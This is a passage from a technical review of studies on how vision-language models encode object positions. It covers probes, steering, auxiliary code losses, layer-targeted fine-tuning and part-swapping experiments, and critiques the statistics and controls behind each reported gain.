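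That would be an advantage when the training questions are easy. But the timing doesn't fit well with the idea that better codes produced the better answers. The code loss fell by 0.34 up to step 1,600 with no benefit over the control, then by only 0.08 in the second half, when the whole gain appeared. Perhaps the codes had to pass some threshold before they helped on photographs, or perhaps any loss that kept the encoder changing would have helped. A run with the target IDs shuffled among the cells would distinguish these explanations, because it would have an extra loss but the wrong positions. It would also help to know the code loss in the control run, which the table leaves out, because learning to answer may have improved the codes there too.

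The two runs may also have used different batches. Both start from the same model, so on the same pictures they should have the same answer loss before the first update, but one starts at 3.30 and the other at 2.71. Kang and colleagues don't say whether the control also used groups of 15 pictures of one object. If it used ordinary mixed batches, the grouping could explain part of the difference.

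How far chance could explain the 6 points depends on the number of validation photographs, which the paper also leaves out. COCO-Spatial has 2,687, but these questions need a pair of objects, and Kelly Cui's group had only 440 questions in its test on COCO photographs. If each run answers $n$ questions and the accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$, an approximate 95% interval for the gain is

$$p_2 - p_1 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

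| Photographs | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|
| 100 | −3 to 15 points |
| 440 | 2 to 10 points |
| 2,687 | 4 to 8 points |

With 440 photographs, the gain is about 26 more correct answers. The formula treats the two tests as independent, although both runs presumably answered the same questions. Counting only the questions where the two runs differ would usually narrow the interval. For instance, if the code loss corrected 40 answers and made 14 others wrong, the interval for 440 photographs would run from about 3 to 9 points.

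These intervals cover only the choice of photographs. Accuracy also varies when the same model is retrained with the examples in a different order, and Kang and colleagues report no repeated runs. If repeats of either run varied with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between one run of each kind would have a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, and a gap of 6 would be encouraging but not conclusive. They also report that both runs began to overfit after their best validation score, so they may have used the same photographs to decide when to stop training and to measure accuracy, which tends to inflate the measured accuracy.

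The experiment is only loosely connected to the diagnosis, because Kang and colleagues had not diagnosed the Qwen2 model they trained. They chose the last six encoder blocks because they believed these matter most for spatial reasoning. Their choice may have been a good one, since Kelly Cui's group found that Qwen2-VL-2B depends heavily on its encoder's position code.

The paper's argument for the loss is a correlation. Models with higher accuracy on COCO-Spatial also changed their answers more under steering, once the effect of noise was subtracted. But steering measures how strongly the later layers respond to a code, while the loss is meant to make the code more accurate and leaves those layers frozen. A model that is better trained overall would probably do well on both measures, without one causing the other.

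### Swapping colours and scrambling positions

Wang and Gao start from a different fault. They argue that information about what an object looks like overwhelms the information about where it is, and that this affects the answers. To test it, they took 50 of their scenes of coloured blocks and rendered each one in three versions. The second version gives every object a different object's colour and leaves the positions alone. The third keeps the colours and scrambles the positions. They put the same questions to Qwen2.5-VL-7B about all three versions and counted how often the answer changed from the original:

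| Question | Colours swapped | Positions scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two objects is closer to a third? | 41.0% | 48.6% |
| Is one object left of, right of, in front of or behind another? | 3.5% | 7.3% |

According to Wang and Gao, a model that knows where the objects are should not change its answer when only the colours change. By that reasoning, the 41.0% should be close to zero, and its closeness to 48.6% would mean that the model relies on colour.

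However, the questions name the objects by their colours. Suppose three cubes of the same size stand in a line, red at 0, blue at 1 and green at 3, and the question is whether the blue or the green cube is closer to the red one. The answer is blue. If the cubes are recoloured so that blue is at 0, green at 1 and red at 3, the answer becomes green. A model with perfect perception *should* change its answer, because swapping the colours of objects with the same shape and size is equivalent to moving them.

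The test is harder to interpret when the objects have different shapes. After the colours are swapped, "the red cube" refers to something only if another cube became red. A distance question names three objects, so most must mention at least one that no longer exists. A fairer test would reword each question to match the new colours, or recolour only objects that the question doesn't mention.

The second row is more informative. Scrambling the positions should change the correct answer to a yes–no question about left and right in roughly half the cases, but the model changed its answer in only 7.3%, perhaps because it was biased towards "yes" or "no". This is good evidence that the model made little use of position on these questions, but it is not evidence that colour was the cause.

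It is also unclear whether these numbers describe the original model or a fine-tuned one. Wang and Gao label them with the name they use elsewhere for a model after plain fine-tuning. They also average over four random seeds, which makes more sense for four fine-tuned models than for one original model that always picks its most probable answer. The faults may therefore come partly from the fine-tuning.

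Wang and Gao offer one intervention as evidence that the model uses its spatial code. At layer 12, they added a probe's direction for the $x$-coordinate to an object's visual tokens. The probe's reading of $x$ then moved the right way in 54 of 60 trials, compared with 29 of 60 for a control vector. But they measured the probe's reading, which was almost certain to change, rather than the model's answer, and they built the control vector so that the probe could not respond to it. Most of the evidence that changing the code changes the answers must therefore come from the training results.

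### A loss on the distances between codes

The loss compares distances between objects in the scene with distances between their codes. Let $x_i$ be the true position of object $i$ and $h_i$ its code, after Wang and Gao have projected out the directions for colour and shape. (For training they take 9 to 11 such directions from classifiers fitted to the original model.) Each pair of objects gets a weight, and the Dirichlet energy adds up the weighted squared distances between codes:

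$$W_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2}{2\tau^2}\right), \qquad E = \sum_{i<j} W_{ij}\,\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2.$$

The weight is close to 1 for near neighbours and close to 0 for distant pairs, and the kernel width $\tau$ sets what counts as near. A large difference between two codes therefore adds much to the loss only if the objects are close together.

In this example, three objects lie on a line at 0, 1 and 3, and each code is a single number to keep the arithmetic short. Wang and Gao set $\tau$ to half the median distance between objects, which is 1 here. The last two columns show each pair's contribution to the energy.

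| Pair | Distance | Weight | Codes (0, 1, 3) | Codes (0, 3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 1 | 0.607 | 0.607 × 1 = 0.61 | 0.607 × 9 = 5.46 |
| First and third | 3 | 0.011 | 0.011 × 9 = 0.10 | 0.011 × 1 = 0.01 |
| Second and third | 2 | 0.135 | 0.135 × 4 = 0.54 | 0.135 × 4 = 0.54 |
| Energy | | | 1.25 | 6.01 |

Codes that match the layout have about a fifth of the energy of codes with the second and third objects swapped. The mirrored codes (3, 2, 0) have the same energy as the matching codes, 1.25, because the formula uses only the distances between codes. This loss therefore can't correct a model that confuses left with right, so the answer loss has to do that. Kang's loss, by contrast, has a specific target vector for each side.

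If all three objects have the same code, the energy is zero, the lowest value possible. Merely dividing the codes (0, 1, 3) by 10 lowers the energy from 1.25 to 0.0125. Wang and Gao argue that the answer loss prevents such a collapse, because a model whose activations carried no information could no longer predict text. That is a weak safeguard, since a model could lose the positions of objects and still produce fluent text. But the formula they actually trained with has a better one. It divides by the total squared distance between the codes:

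$$R = \frac{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}\,\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2}{\sum_{i,j}\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2 + \varepsilon}, \qquad \varepsilon = 10^{-8}.$$

For the codes (0, 1, 3) this ratio is 1.25/14, or 0.089, and for (0, 3, 1) it is 6.01/14, or 0.43. Dividing all the codes by 10 leaves both values practically unchanged, so the model gains nothing by shrinking them. Identical codes still score zero because of the small $\varepsilon$, but training does not push the codes toward this solution until they have nearly merged.

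A milder collapse is still possible. The codes (0, 0.33, 3) almost merge the two nearby objects and keep the third far away, yet they score 0.070, which is better than the 0.089 of the true positions. In several dimensions, the ratio is lowest when all the codes lie on a single line, so minimising it alone would flatten a room into one dimension. The answer loss may well prevent this when $\lambda$ is moderate. When Wang and Gao raised $\lambda$ to 9, accuracy fell below that of plain fine-tuning, and flattening could be one cause.

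The choice of objects could matter even more. According to the appendix, the loss covers only the objects named in the question. A question about left and right names two, which form a single pair. The squared distance between their codes then appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, leaving $R = W_{12}$ whatever the codes are, apart from a negligible effect of $\varepsilon$. The loss is therefore constant and has no effect on the weights. If the training worked as described, only the questions about which of two objects is closer to a third could have shaped the code.

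### What the theorems establish

Wang and Gao support the loss with five theorems. They stack the codes of a scene's $m$ objects as the rows of a matrix $H$ and write the energy as $\operatorname{tr}(H^{\top}LH)$. Here $L$ is the graph Laplacian, which has each object's total weight on the diagonal and the negated pair weights elsewhere.

The first theorem identifies the codes with the lowest energy under a constraint that rules out collapse. A singular value decomposition splits $H$ into patterns $u_k$ over the objects, each with a strength $\sigma_k$, and the energy becomes

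$$E = \sum_k \sigma_k^2\, u_k^{\top} L\, u_k.$$

The constraint sets a lower bound on each of the first few strengths. At the minimum, each strength equals its lower bound, and the patterns are those with the smallest $u_k^{\top}Lu_k$, which are the eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues. The first eigenvector has the same value for every object, so subtracting the mean removes it. The next ones change slowly from neighbour to neighbour, so they can serve as rough coordinates. The ratio $R$ used in training has no such lower bound on the strengths, so the theorem does not describe its minimum.

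According to the second theorem, the patterns approach real spatial axes as the number of objects grows and $\tau$ shrinks. In an evenly filled cube, they approach $\cos \pi x$, $\cos \pi y$ and $\cos \pi z$, each of which falls steadily from one side of the cube to the other. The training scenes are far from that limit. The appendix describes them as having three to eight objects, all resting on the floor. On an evenly filled square floor, the third pattern would be the product $\cos \pi x \cos \pi y$, which does not depend on height.

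The third theorem states that a linear function of such codes can answer simple questions about order along an axis, but the model still has to learn that function. The fourth states that if only three directions of the code matter, the error after $N$ examples shrinks like $3/N$ instead of $d/N$, where $d$ is about 4,000. Wang and Gao acknowledge that the proof assumes the learner already knows which three directions these are. The proof also covers only linear regression, not the fine-tuning of a network.

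The fifth theorem comes closest to a guarantee that the loss improves answers. For small $\lambda$, the spatial error changes by

$$-\lambda\,\beta\,(R_{\text{now}} - R_{\text{min}}) + O(\lambda^2),$$

so the error falls if $\beta$ is positive. But $\beta$ measures whether lowering the Dirichlet ratio also lowers the spatial error, and its sign is exactly what is in dispute. Wang and Gao give plausible reasons for expecting it to be positive, without proving it. If it were negative, the same formula would predict harm.

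### Five hundred steps on coloured blocks

Wang and Gao fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B on questions about their synthetic scenes. They added rank-16 LoRA matrices to the attention in nine middle layers and averaged the Dirichlet loss over five of these layers. Each run lasted 500 steps of four examples, less than one pass through the 2,988 training questions, and took an hour or less on a single H100 GPU. They averaged the results over four seeds.

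They compared the loss with three other ways of using the same training budget. The first is plain LoRA fine-tuning on the answers. The second keeps the Dirichlet penalty but computes the weights from pixel distances instead of distances in the scene. The third trains the model to write out the objects' coordinates as text. The tests are VSI-Bench, which has 5,130 questions about first-person videos, and MindCube, which has questions about scenes shown from only a few viewpoints.

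| | Qwen, VSI-Bench | Qwen, MindCube | InternVL, VSI-Bench | InternVL, MindCube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 29.3% | 41.3% | 36.7% | 45.2% |
| Pixel distances | 28.7% | 39.8% | 36.5% | 44.7% |
| Coordinates as text | 28.8% | 38.5% | 36.0% | 43.1% |
| Dirichlet loss | 35.6% | 48.3% | 42.4% | 51.7% |

Adding the Dirichlet loss improved scores by 5.7 to 7.0 points over plain fine-tuning in all four comparisons. Gains this large on thousands of questions are unlikely to come from the choice of questions. The coloured blocks also look nothing like the videos.

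The pixel-distance run is the most useful comparison. It used the same kind of extra loss with a different geometry and brought no gain, so an extra loss alone doesn't explain the improvement. Kang's experiment had no such control. The description of the pixel-distance run is incomplete, however. Pixel distances change from frame to frame as the camera moves, and Wang and Gao don't explain how they combined them or say whether they tuned $\lambda$ for this run. They cite Kang's paper for the run, but the run used the Dirichlet penalty and had no spatial ID as a target, so it doesn't show that Kang's loss fails.

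The scores for the ten VSI-Bench tasks are less tidy than the totals:

| Task | Qwen, plain | Qwen, Dirichlet | InternVL, plain | InternVL, Dirichlet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction, easy | 47.9 | 60.0 | 49.8 | 60.7 |
| Direction, medium | 37.1 | 45.5 | 33.9 | 43.4 |
| Direction, hard | 24.5 | 37.2 | 26.1 | 29.4 |
| Absolute distance | 19.5 | 28.9 | 80.8 | 89.1 |
| Relative distance | 30.4 | 35.8 | 26.5 | 33.4 |
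| Object size | 26.3 | 31.3 | 28.4 | 28.3 |
| Room size | 29.3 | 33.4 | 43.1 | 49.3 |
| Order of appearance | 37.3 | 41.5 | 34.0 | 38.4 |
| Route planning | 33.6 | 37.7 | 33.6 | 36.8 |
| Object count | 7.4 | 7.2 | 10.9 | 11.8 |

The largest gain Wang and Gao claim is 12.1 points, for Qwen on the easy direction questions. Qwen did not improve on object counting, nor did InternVL on object size. Wang and Gao expected little gain on route planning and order of appearance, which depend on time and sequence, but both still rose by 3 to 4 points, about as much as room size did in Qwen. A loss on the layout of objects would not obviously help a model identify which object appeared first, so part of the gain may be general rather than specific to space.

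Some of the numbers contain mistakes. On the hard direction questions, the paper reports a gain of 6.8 points for Qwen, but the scores differ by 12.7. For InternVL it reports a gain of 7.3, but the scores differ by 3.3. On relative distance it reports a loss of 0.2 for InternVL, although the scores rise by 6.9. InternVL's 80.8% on absolute distance, four times Qwen's score, also looks odd. Every baseline's overall score is the plain average of the ten tasks, but the Dirichlet columns average 35.9 and 42.1 instead of the printed 35.6 and 42.4. The differences in the overall scores are small, but the single-task gains are uncertain until someone recomputes them.

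A more serious omission is the original models' scores before fine-tuning. The easy, medium and hard direction questions offer two, three and four choices, so both models scored close to chance after plain fine-tuning. Training on coloured blocks may have damaged their existing abilities, and the Dirichlet loss might then have limited the damage without adding any new skill. Evaluating each unmodified model once would settle this.

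The choice of $\lambda$ raises another problem. Overall accuracy on VSI-Bench varied with it as follows:

| $\lambda$ | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29.3% | 29.5% | 32.3% | 35.6% | 28.6% |
| InternVL3-8B | 36.7% | 39.1% | 42.4% | 37.2% | 35.8% |

According to the appendix, Wang and Gao chose $\lambda$ by accuracy on validation questions, which gave 0.3 for Qwen and 1 for InternVL. But at 0.3 Qwen scored 29.5%, a gain of 0.2 points. The 35.6% in the main results matches $\lambda = 3$, the best value on the benchmark itself. If they chose $\lambda$ on the benchmark, the 6.3-point gain is too optimistic. For InternVL, the main result matches the appendix's value of 1, so its 5.7-point gain is better evidence. However, raising $\lambda$ to 3 cut that gain to half a point, so anyone applying the loss to a new model would have to search for the right value.

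The tables don't show the spread across the four seeds, but Wang and Gao warn that differences below 2 points are exploratory and that small effects in their project sometimes shrank when they doubled the number of seeds.

They did not repeat the colour-swap test on the models trained with the Dirichlet loss. Since the 41.0% apparently comes from plain fine-tuning, the comparison would have needed only one more evaluation, on the same scenes with reworded questions. They also don't report how far the Dirichlet ratio fell in training, so we don't know whether the models with better scores had codes that matched the scenes more closely.

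## Training only the layers that the diagnosis points to

A diagnosis can guide training without an extra loss term. The researcher keeps the usual loss on the answer and uses the diagnosis to choose which weights to train. If the encoder locates a dog but the language model mishandles its position, it seems sensible to freeze the encoder and train the language model.

Research on text models gives a reason for caution. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether finding the layer where a language model stores a fact shows which layer to edit to change that fact. They located facts with a form of activation patching, then edited the weights of different layers. Edits also worked in layers that patching had not singled out, and the patching results did not show which layer was best to edit.

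Gazak, Swindle and Fletcher follow a spatial fault from diagnosis to repair in *Sophon*, which is also the name of their test.

### Red dots and blue dots

Each Sophon picture shows a pattern of 30 to 60 blue dots on a plain grey background with gridlines, and the same pattern in red after a shift, a rotation or a change of size. The pictures contain no objects, so a model can't rely on knowing where objects usually are. Some questions ask whether the two patterns line up, or which way the red dots should move to line up. Others ask which of two pictures is better aligned, or how large the rotation or change of size is. The dots lie along a single horizontal axis, on an ordinary grid, or in polar coordinates, where the directions are "inward" and "outward" instead of "left" and "right".

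On questions that don't ask for a number, open models of about 7 billion parameters scored 47 to 52%, close to guessing. A compressed 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL scored 54.7%. Among closed models, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 77.2%, GPT-5.4 81.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 82.6%. Thirty untrained people scored 84 to 94% on seven of the eight groups of questions, and 71% on the eighth, directions in polar coordinates.

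The open models can do well on spatial tests. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 88.8% on the spatial part of BLINK, yet it answered "counterclockwise" to all 200 of one set of Sophon's rotation questions. The closed models also have a failure that is not visible in their averages: all three scored between 46 and 52% on the direction of a rotation.

### What the probes found

Gazak and colleagues trained linear probes on five vision encoders, and the probes identified the direction of the change correctly in 83 to 85% of pictures. The probes scored 97 to 100% for shifts and changes of size, but only 57 to 78% for rotation. The group also trained probes on the language models of four VLMs, at the token where the model gives its answer. These probes, which only had to distinguish left from right, scored 80 to 86% in every model, including at the final layer.

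The language models can also do the comparison. When LLaVA-NeXT was given the dots' coordinates as text instead of a picture, its accuracy on the single-axis questions rose from 47% to 89% for alignment and from 41% to 85% for direction. So the encoder has the information, some of it reaches the answer token, and the language model can use it when it comes as text. Gazak and colleagues conclude that the fault is in routing, meaning the model fails to turn the information it holds into the right word.

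They add that when a model answers wrongly, the correct word is typically its second choice. This is weak evidence, because the question lists the possible answers. A model that guessed between "left" and "right" would also rank the correct word second whenever it was wrong.

The routing diagnosis fits shifts much better than rotations. The encoder probes already did poorly on rotation, and the probes in the language model tested only left versus right.

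### Late layers show the fault, earlier layers repair it

To see where an answer takes shape, Gazak and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's last step to the activations of earlier layers. Let $h_\ell$ be the activation at the answer token after layer $\ell$, and let $w_{\text{correct}}$ and $w_{\text{opposite}}$ be the weights with which the model computes the logits of the two candidate words. The gap at that layer is

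$$g_\ell = (w_{\text{correct}} - w_{\text{opposite}})^{\top} h_\ell.$$

In the original models, the logit gap between the correct word and its opposite favoured the correct word 48 to 51% of the time at every layer, which is about chance. After LoRA fine-tuning on 1,000 Sophon examples, the gap rose in the later layers and ended between 1.8 and 6.7. A gap of 1.8 gives the correct word a probability of about 86% against its opposite.

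These curves suggest that the problem lies in the late layers. To test this, Gazak and colleagues split each language model into its last five layers and all earlier layers, then trained LoRA matrices in only one of the two parts. They tested the trained models on a balanced set with 200 questions for each direction.

Training the last five layers recovered between −3% and 17% of the gain from training the whole language model, and the gap stayed below 0.7. The paper reports that training the earlier layers recovered between 96% and 102% of the gain. The gap then appeared in the last five layers, although their weights had not changed. Accuracy reached 82.5% in LLaVA-OneVision, 84.2% in LLaVA-NeXT and 86.1% in Idefics3.

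The late layers choose a word using the output of earlier layers, so the contrast between the candidate words becomes visible in the late layers whichever layer is responsible for it. The layers where an error becomes visible are therefore not necessarily the ones to train.

A second experiment supports this. Gazak and colleagues trained LoRA matrices in the encoder and the whole language model together, then deleted them part by part. Deleting the matrices in the last five language layers changed accuracy by at most 1.4 points, and deleting those in the encoder changed it by at most 1.3. Deleting those in the earlier language layers lowered accuracy by 18 to 36 points, returning every model to about its original accuracy.

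Training the encoder alone left three of the four models at their starting level. Training the projector alone had little effect on LLaVA-OneVision and Idefics3 and lowered Qwen2.5-VL from 56.5% to 43.0%. The broad diagnosis, that the language model needs repair rather than the encoder, was therefore right for this task. It may not be right for others, since Kang and colleagues trained only encoder weights and saw a gain on photographs.

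The software that Gazak and colleagues used to run the models ignores LoRA matrices in the vision encoder without warning, which can make encoder training look useless in such comparisons. They avoided the problem by merging the matrices into the original weights before testing.

### How far the experiment locates the repair

The trained part, which the paper calls the middle of the stack, is the first 23 of 28 layers in two models and the first 27 of 32 in the other two. The experiment therefore shows that training only the layers before the last five is enough, but not that the middle layers are the ones that matter. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the words of the question attend to the picture most strongly in layers 7 to 18. Those layers would be natural to train on their own, but the study doesn't include such a run.

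The earlier part also has about five times as many layers as the later part, and so roughly five times as many trainable parameters. This probably explains little of the difference in results, because LoRA matrices in five layers are still large for a task that mostly involves choosing between two words. Training five middle layers and comparing them with the last five would control for size and narrow down the location.

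Qwen2.5-VL falls outside the 96 to 102% range that the paper gives for all four models. Training the whole language model raised its score from 56.5% to 64.6%, while training only the earlier layers raised it to 70.8%. The second gain is 177% of the first (14.3 points against 8.1), so including the last five layers made the result worse for this model.

The failure of late training is also hard to reconcile with the probes. A linear probe at the final layer computes a weighted sum of the answer token's activation. The difference between the logits for "left" and "right" is also a weighted sum of that activation, apart from a normalisation step. If a weighted sum separates left from right in 80 to 86% of pictures, training the matrix that produces the logits should reach similar accuracy on those questions. Gazak and colleagues trained only this matrix in Qwen2.5-VL but recovered 10 to 19%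 of the gain.

They suggest that the earlier layers encode the information in a form that the frozen late layers cannot use. But in these runs the late layers, or the output matrix, were free to change. Perhaps 1,000 examples spread over many kinds of question were too few to find the right direction. The probes' scores may also be less meaningful than they look, because they were about equal at all five depths tested, though one would expect them to rise as the model processes the image. Probes trained on shuffled labels would help to decide between these explanations.

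Gazak and colleagues also measured the angle between the probe's direction and the difference between the two words' weights. It was 81 to 88 degrees in every model, before and after training, and they infer that training worked by some means other than aligning the two. The angle is weak evidence about how training worked, because two classifiers can both be accurate and still have nearly perpendicular directions in a space of 4,000 dimensions. After training, the word weights gave the correct word 92 to 98% of the time in three of the models.

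### What the training did not repair

Qwen2.5-VL's average on Sophon rose from 54.7% to 80.2% after training on 1,000 examples, and to 89.2% after 10,000. These were separate runs that also trained the encoder, and much of the gain came from questions about alignment. After 1,000 examples, the model was right at least 98% of the time about whether patterns on the ordinary grid lined up. Its accuracy on the direction of horizontal shifts rose only from 49% to 59%, and its accuracy on vertical shifts fell from 53% to 48%. LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy on vertical shifts fell from 50% to 8%, so it had learned to give the wrong word almost every time. The models in the comparison of layers did far better on directions, which suggests that the outcome depends a good deal on the details of training.

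Neither model got better at naming the direction of a rotation in any run. Both learned to tell every time whether a rotated pattern was out of line, but they named the direction correctly only 48 to 51% of the time. Training Qwen2.5-VL only on 1,000 rotation questions left its accuracy on direction at 51% and lowered its accuracy on shifts from 47% to 30.5%.

The model's average error in estimating the angle fell from 22.3 to 10.5 degrees, but it had mostly switched from one habitual answer to a few others nearer the middle of the range, and 44% of its answers fell on just three values. Because the true angles are spread evenly between 0 and 45 degrees, such a switch can lower the error by itself. Always answering 45 gives an average error of 22.5 degrees, and always answering 22.5 gives 11.25.

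It is unclear which stage is at fault here. The low probe scores suggest that the encoder represents rotation poorly, at least in a form a linear probe can decode. But the closed models failed too, and people were only moderately good at estimating the angle. Their estimates correlated with the true angle at 0.69 in polar pictures and 0.20 on the ordinary grid, from 30 answers each.

Training transferred mainly from polar pictures to the ordinary grid. After training on the grid alone, Qwen2.5-VL scored 93.0% on grid questions but only 51.7% on polar questions, up from 50.8%. Its accuracy on polar questions about direction fell from 51% to 26%, because it kept answering with grid words such as "left". Training on polar pictures alone raised its grid accuracy from 55.4% to 77.6%. Two other models gained 8.5 and 13.1 points on polar questions after training on the grid. The models must therefore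 have partly learned which words to use with which kind of picture.

New pairs of colours also lowered accuracy by 11 to 30 points in the models whose earlier layers had been trained. Swapping the roles of red and blue lowered it by 17 to 26 points in three of them, but by only 2 in LLaVA-NeXT. Changing the background or the shape of the dots mostly lowered accuracy by a few points at most, so the models were not just matching the appearance of the training pictures. They still reached 65% to 90% accuracy on horizontal shifts when shown a single red dot and a single blue one, which turns a question about a shift into an ordinary question about which of two things is farther left.

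Training did not make the models' own descriptions more reliable. When Gazak and colleagues asked the models to describe the picture first and give the direction in a second turn, training raised Qwen2.5-VL from 52% to 57% and left LLaVA-NeXT at about 52%. The share of descriptions that mentioned the correct direction fell in all three models tested, by as much as 29 points in LLaVA-OneVision.

That last measure is crude because it is based on the direction in which the red dots *should* move. When the answer is "left", an accurate remark that the dots lie too far to the right would count as a failure. Final-answer accuracy is better evidence, and it suggests that the repair works mainly when the model answers immediately.

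### The gain on BLINK

The paper also reports a gain on photographs. Averaged over three training runs, Qwen2.5-VL's score on the spatial part of BLINK rose from 88.8% to 93.2%. There are only 143 questions in this part, so the gain amounts to about six more correct answers. Treating the two tests as independent, a 95% interval for it runs from about −2 to 11 points. The score was lower again after 5,000 and 10,000 examples. The other three models all lost accuracy, as single runs of each show:

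| BLINK, spatial part | Before | Earlier language layers trained | Encoder and language model trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 88.8% | 90.2% | 92.3% |
| Idefics3 | 85.0% | 83.2% | 82.5% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 83.2% | 81.1% | 81.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 68.5% | 60.8% | 61.5% |

Most of these changes could be due to chance. LLaVA-NeXT answered about ten fewer BLINK questions correctly but gained 6 to 9 points on two versions of What'sUp. On this evidence, training on dots did little harm to answers about photographs, but it is unclear whether it improved them.

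### Exchanging the parts of a fine-tuned model

A researcher can also test afterward which part of a model a successful fine-tuning improved. Enhao Cui and colleagues did this with SpatialLadder-3B, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B that another group had fine-tuned for spatial reasoning. The fine-tuning had changed every block of the vision encoder, the projector, and nearly all of the language model. Cui's team built two hybrids, each combining the vision side of one model with the language model of the other, and tested them on the relative-position questions of CV-Bench. The last column gives accuracy on 64 counter questions about depth, where the farther object is the lower one.

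| Encoder and projector | Language model | Relative position | Depth, counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | original | 76.1% | 54.7% |
| fine-tuned | fine-tuned | 84.1% | 45.3% |
| original | fine-tuned | 85.3% | 39.1% |
| fine-tuned | original | 72.0% | 56.2% |

Combining the fine-tuned language model with the original encoder produced slightly more than the full gain from fine-tuning. Combining the fine-tuned encoder with the original language model did worse than the model without fine-tuning. Whether the projector came from the original or the fine-tuned model made little difference.

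This result agrees with Sophon's, using everyday photographs and a model trained in a different way, but it is a single case. The group examined three other fine-tuned versions of the same model, but two were no better than the original on these questions and the third gained only 1.8 points, so there was little improvement to trace. The second hybrid could also have done poorly because of a mismatch, since the fine-tuned encoder and its language model had adapted to each other.

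The results in the depth column are a reason to check further before calling the change a repair. The language model that improved the answers about position did worse on the counter questions, getting about ten fewer of the 64 right when paired with the original encoder. It may now rely more on height in the picture, though the sample is too small to be sure.

### Near-perfect probes, few corrections

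Training is expensive, and if the information is already in the activations, it would be cheaper to bring it out with steering. Work on a text model suggests that this often fails. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen 2.5 7B descriptions of 400 medical cases, of which 144 needed urgent action. The model recognised 65 of these, or 45%. A linear probe on its activations separated urgent from harmless cases almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.982. (AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a random urgent case a higher score than a random harmless one.)

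Basu and colleagues then tried to correct the 79 missed cases by steering the model with the difference between its average activations for recognised and missed cases. At normal strength, this corrected 5 missed cases but made the model miss 5 of the 65 it had recognised, while a random vector corrected 7 and made it miss 7. At ten times the strength, the difference vector corrected 19 and made it miss 4. Steering towards "urgent" could easily cause false alarms among the 256 harmless cases, which these counts leave out.

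Another method split the activations into 16,384 features and found 3,695 linked to urgent cases. Holding the 20 most relevant features at the values typical of recognised cases did not change any answers.

These numbers overstate the gap between what the model encoded internally and what it wrote. A program scored the answers by looking for key phrases, and an improved version of it raised the model's score from 45% to 73%. The probe's score may also be inflated, because the probe could have picked up on who wrote each case. Doctors wrote 132 of the urgent cases but only 68 of the harmless ones, and the other 188 harmless cases were real patient messages. A probe that detected only whether a doctor had written the case would reach an AUROC of about 0.83.

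Even so, every method failed to correct most of the missed cases, and Basu and colleagues suggest that training the weights might work where steering did not. In Sophon, training worked for shifts and changes of size, but Gazak and colleagues did not try steering, so nobody has compared the two on the same fault.

Basu and colleagues also propose leaving the model unchanged and using the probe as a monitor that sends doubtful cases to a person. The same would be possible for left and right in Sophon, where the probes were 80 to 86% accurate, close to what the better fine-tuned models achieved on directions. Each kind of question would need its own probe and labelled examples to train it.

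## Arguments for and against training on the model's own code

Training on the spatial code changes the activations from which researchers read it, whereas monitoring with a probe leaves the model unchanged. The two groups that tried such training report gains of about 6 points, but their controls have gaps, so the choice between a loss on the spatial code and other kinds of training still depends largely on general arguments.

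### A gradient after the answers are right

The simplest argument for a code loss is that it goes on changing the weights when the answer loss no longer can. If the model gives the correct word the probability $p$, the answer loss is $-\log p$, and its gradient with respect to that word's logit is

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{answer}}}{\partial \ell} = -(1-p).$$

In Kang and colleagues' run, the size of this gradient fell from about 0.93 at the start to below 0.01 by step 1,600. If the code loss is one minus the cosine of the angle $\theta$ between the code and its target, its gradient with respect to the code has size $\sin\theta/\lVert\hat\Delta\rVert$. The cosine was about 0.59 at step 1,600, so for a code of fixed length, the code loss's gradient was still about 80% of its maximum.

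However, the answer loss vanished because the synthetic questions were easy, and more varied ones would have kept it higher for longer. Once the answer loss is nearly flat, it gives almost no signal about whether a change to the code helps the answer, and the code loss sends no gradient to the layers after the code. Models often encode positions that they don't use, so a corrected code could easily go unused too. In Kang's run the language model was frozen, so its later layers still used the code to whatever extent they had before. Neither group tried the bolder method of training the model directly to use the code, which would mean inserting the code for another place at the word "dog" and training the model to answer as if the dog were there.

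Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Representation Alignment for Multimodal Large Language Models*, make a broader version of the argument that doesn't require the answer loss to vanish. Training on a caption about a group of people holding a large flag does little to make a model retain the number of people or their arrangement. Yoon and colleagues compared LLaVA's visual tokens with the output of its CLIP encoder and found that similarity dropped sharply after the early layers. They infer that supervising only the text output leads the model to discard visual detail. The drop could also mean that the model stores the same detail in another form. That would fit better with the readouts of Fu and colleagues, which lost little accuracy before the final layer.

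### Right answers by a wrong route

An answer loss can't distinguish a model that uses the picture from one that guesses well. Suppose the lamp is above the rug in nine of ten training pictures. A model that ignores the picture and gives "above" a probability of 90% has an average answer loss of 0.33, most of it from the one picture where the lamp is lower. If the lamp is above the rug in all ten, the model can bring the loss to zero by always answering "above". A loss on the spatial code at "lamp" would still penalise the model for failing to represent where the lamp is.

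But a model can learn a correct code and still guess from the objects' names, because the loss only requires the activation to hold the position. To break that habit, training needs pictures in which guessing gives the wrong answer, like the counter examples of Min and colleagues. Kang's synthetic scenes already show each pair of objects in every arrangement equally often, so the names don't help predict the answer and the argument adds little there. The argument is stronger for ordinary photographs, where guessing from names often works, but someone has to supply the positions for those.

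### Accuracy and steerability

Kang and colleagues also cite the correlation between a model's accuracy and its steerability, which they define as how much opposing spatial IDs change the model's answers beyond the effect of noise. They measured steerability in the middle third of each model's layers.

The paper plots the two measures against each other but gives no correlation coefficient. If the plot covers the same 11 models as the paper's main steering test, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.6 to be significant at the 5% level. Even that threshold assumes the models are independent, but they come from five families whose members share training data and components.

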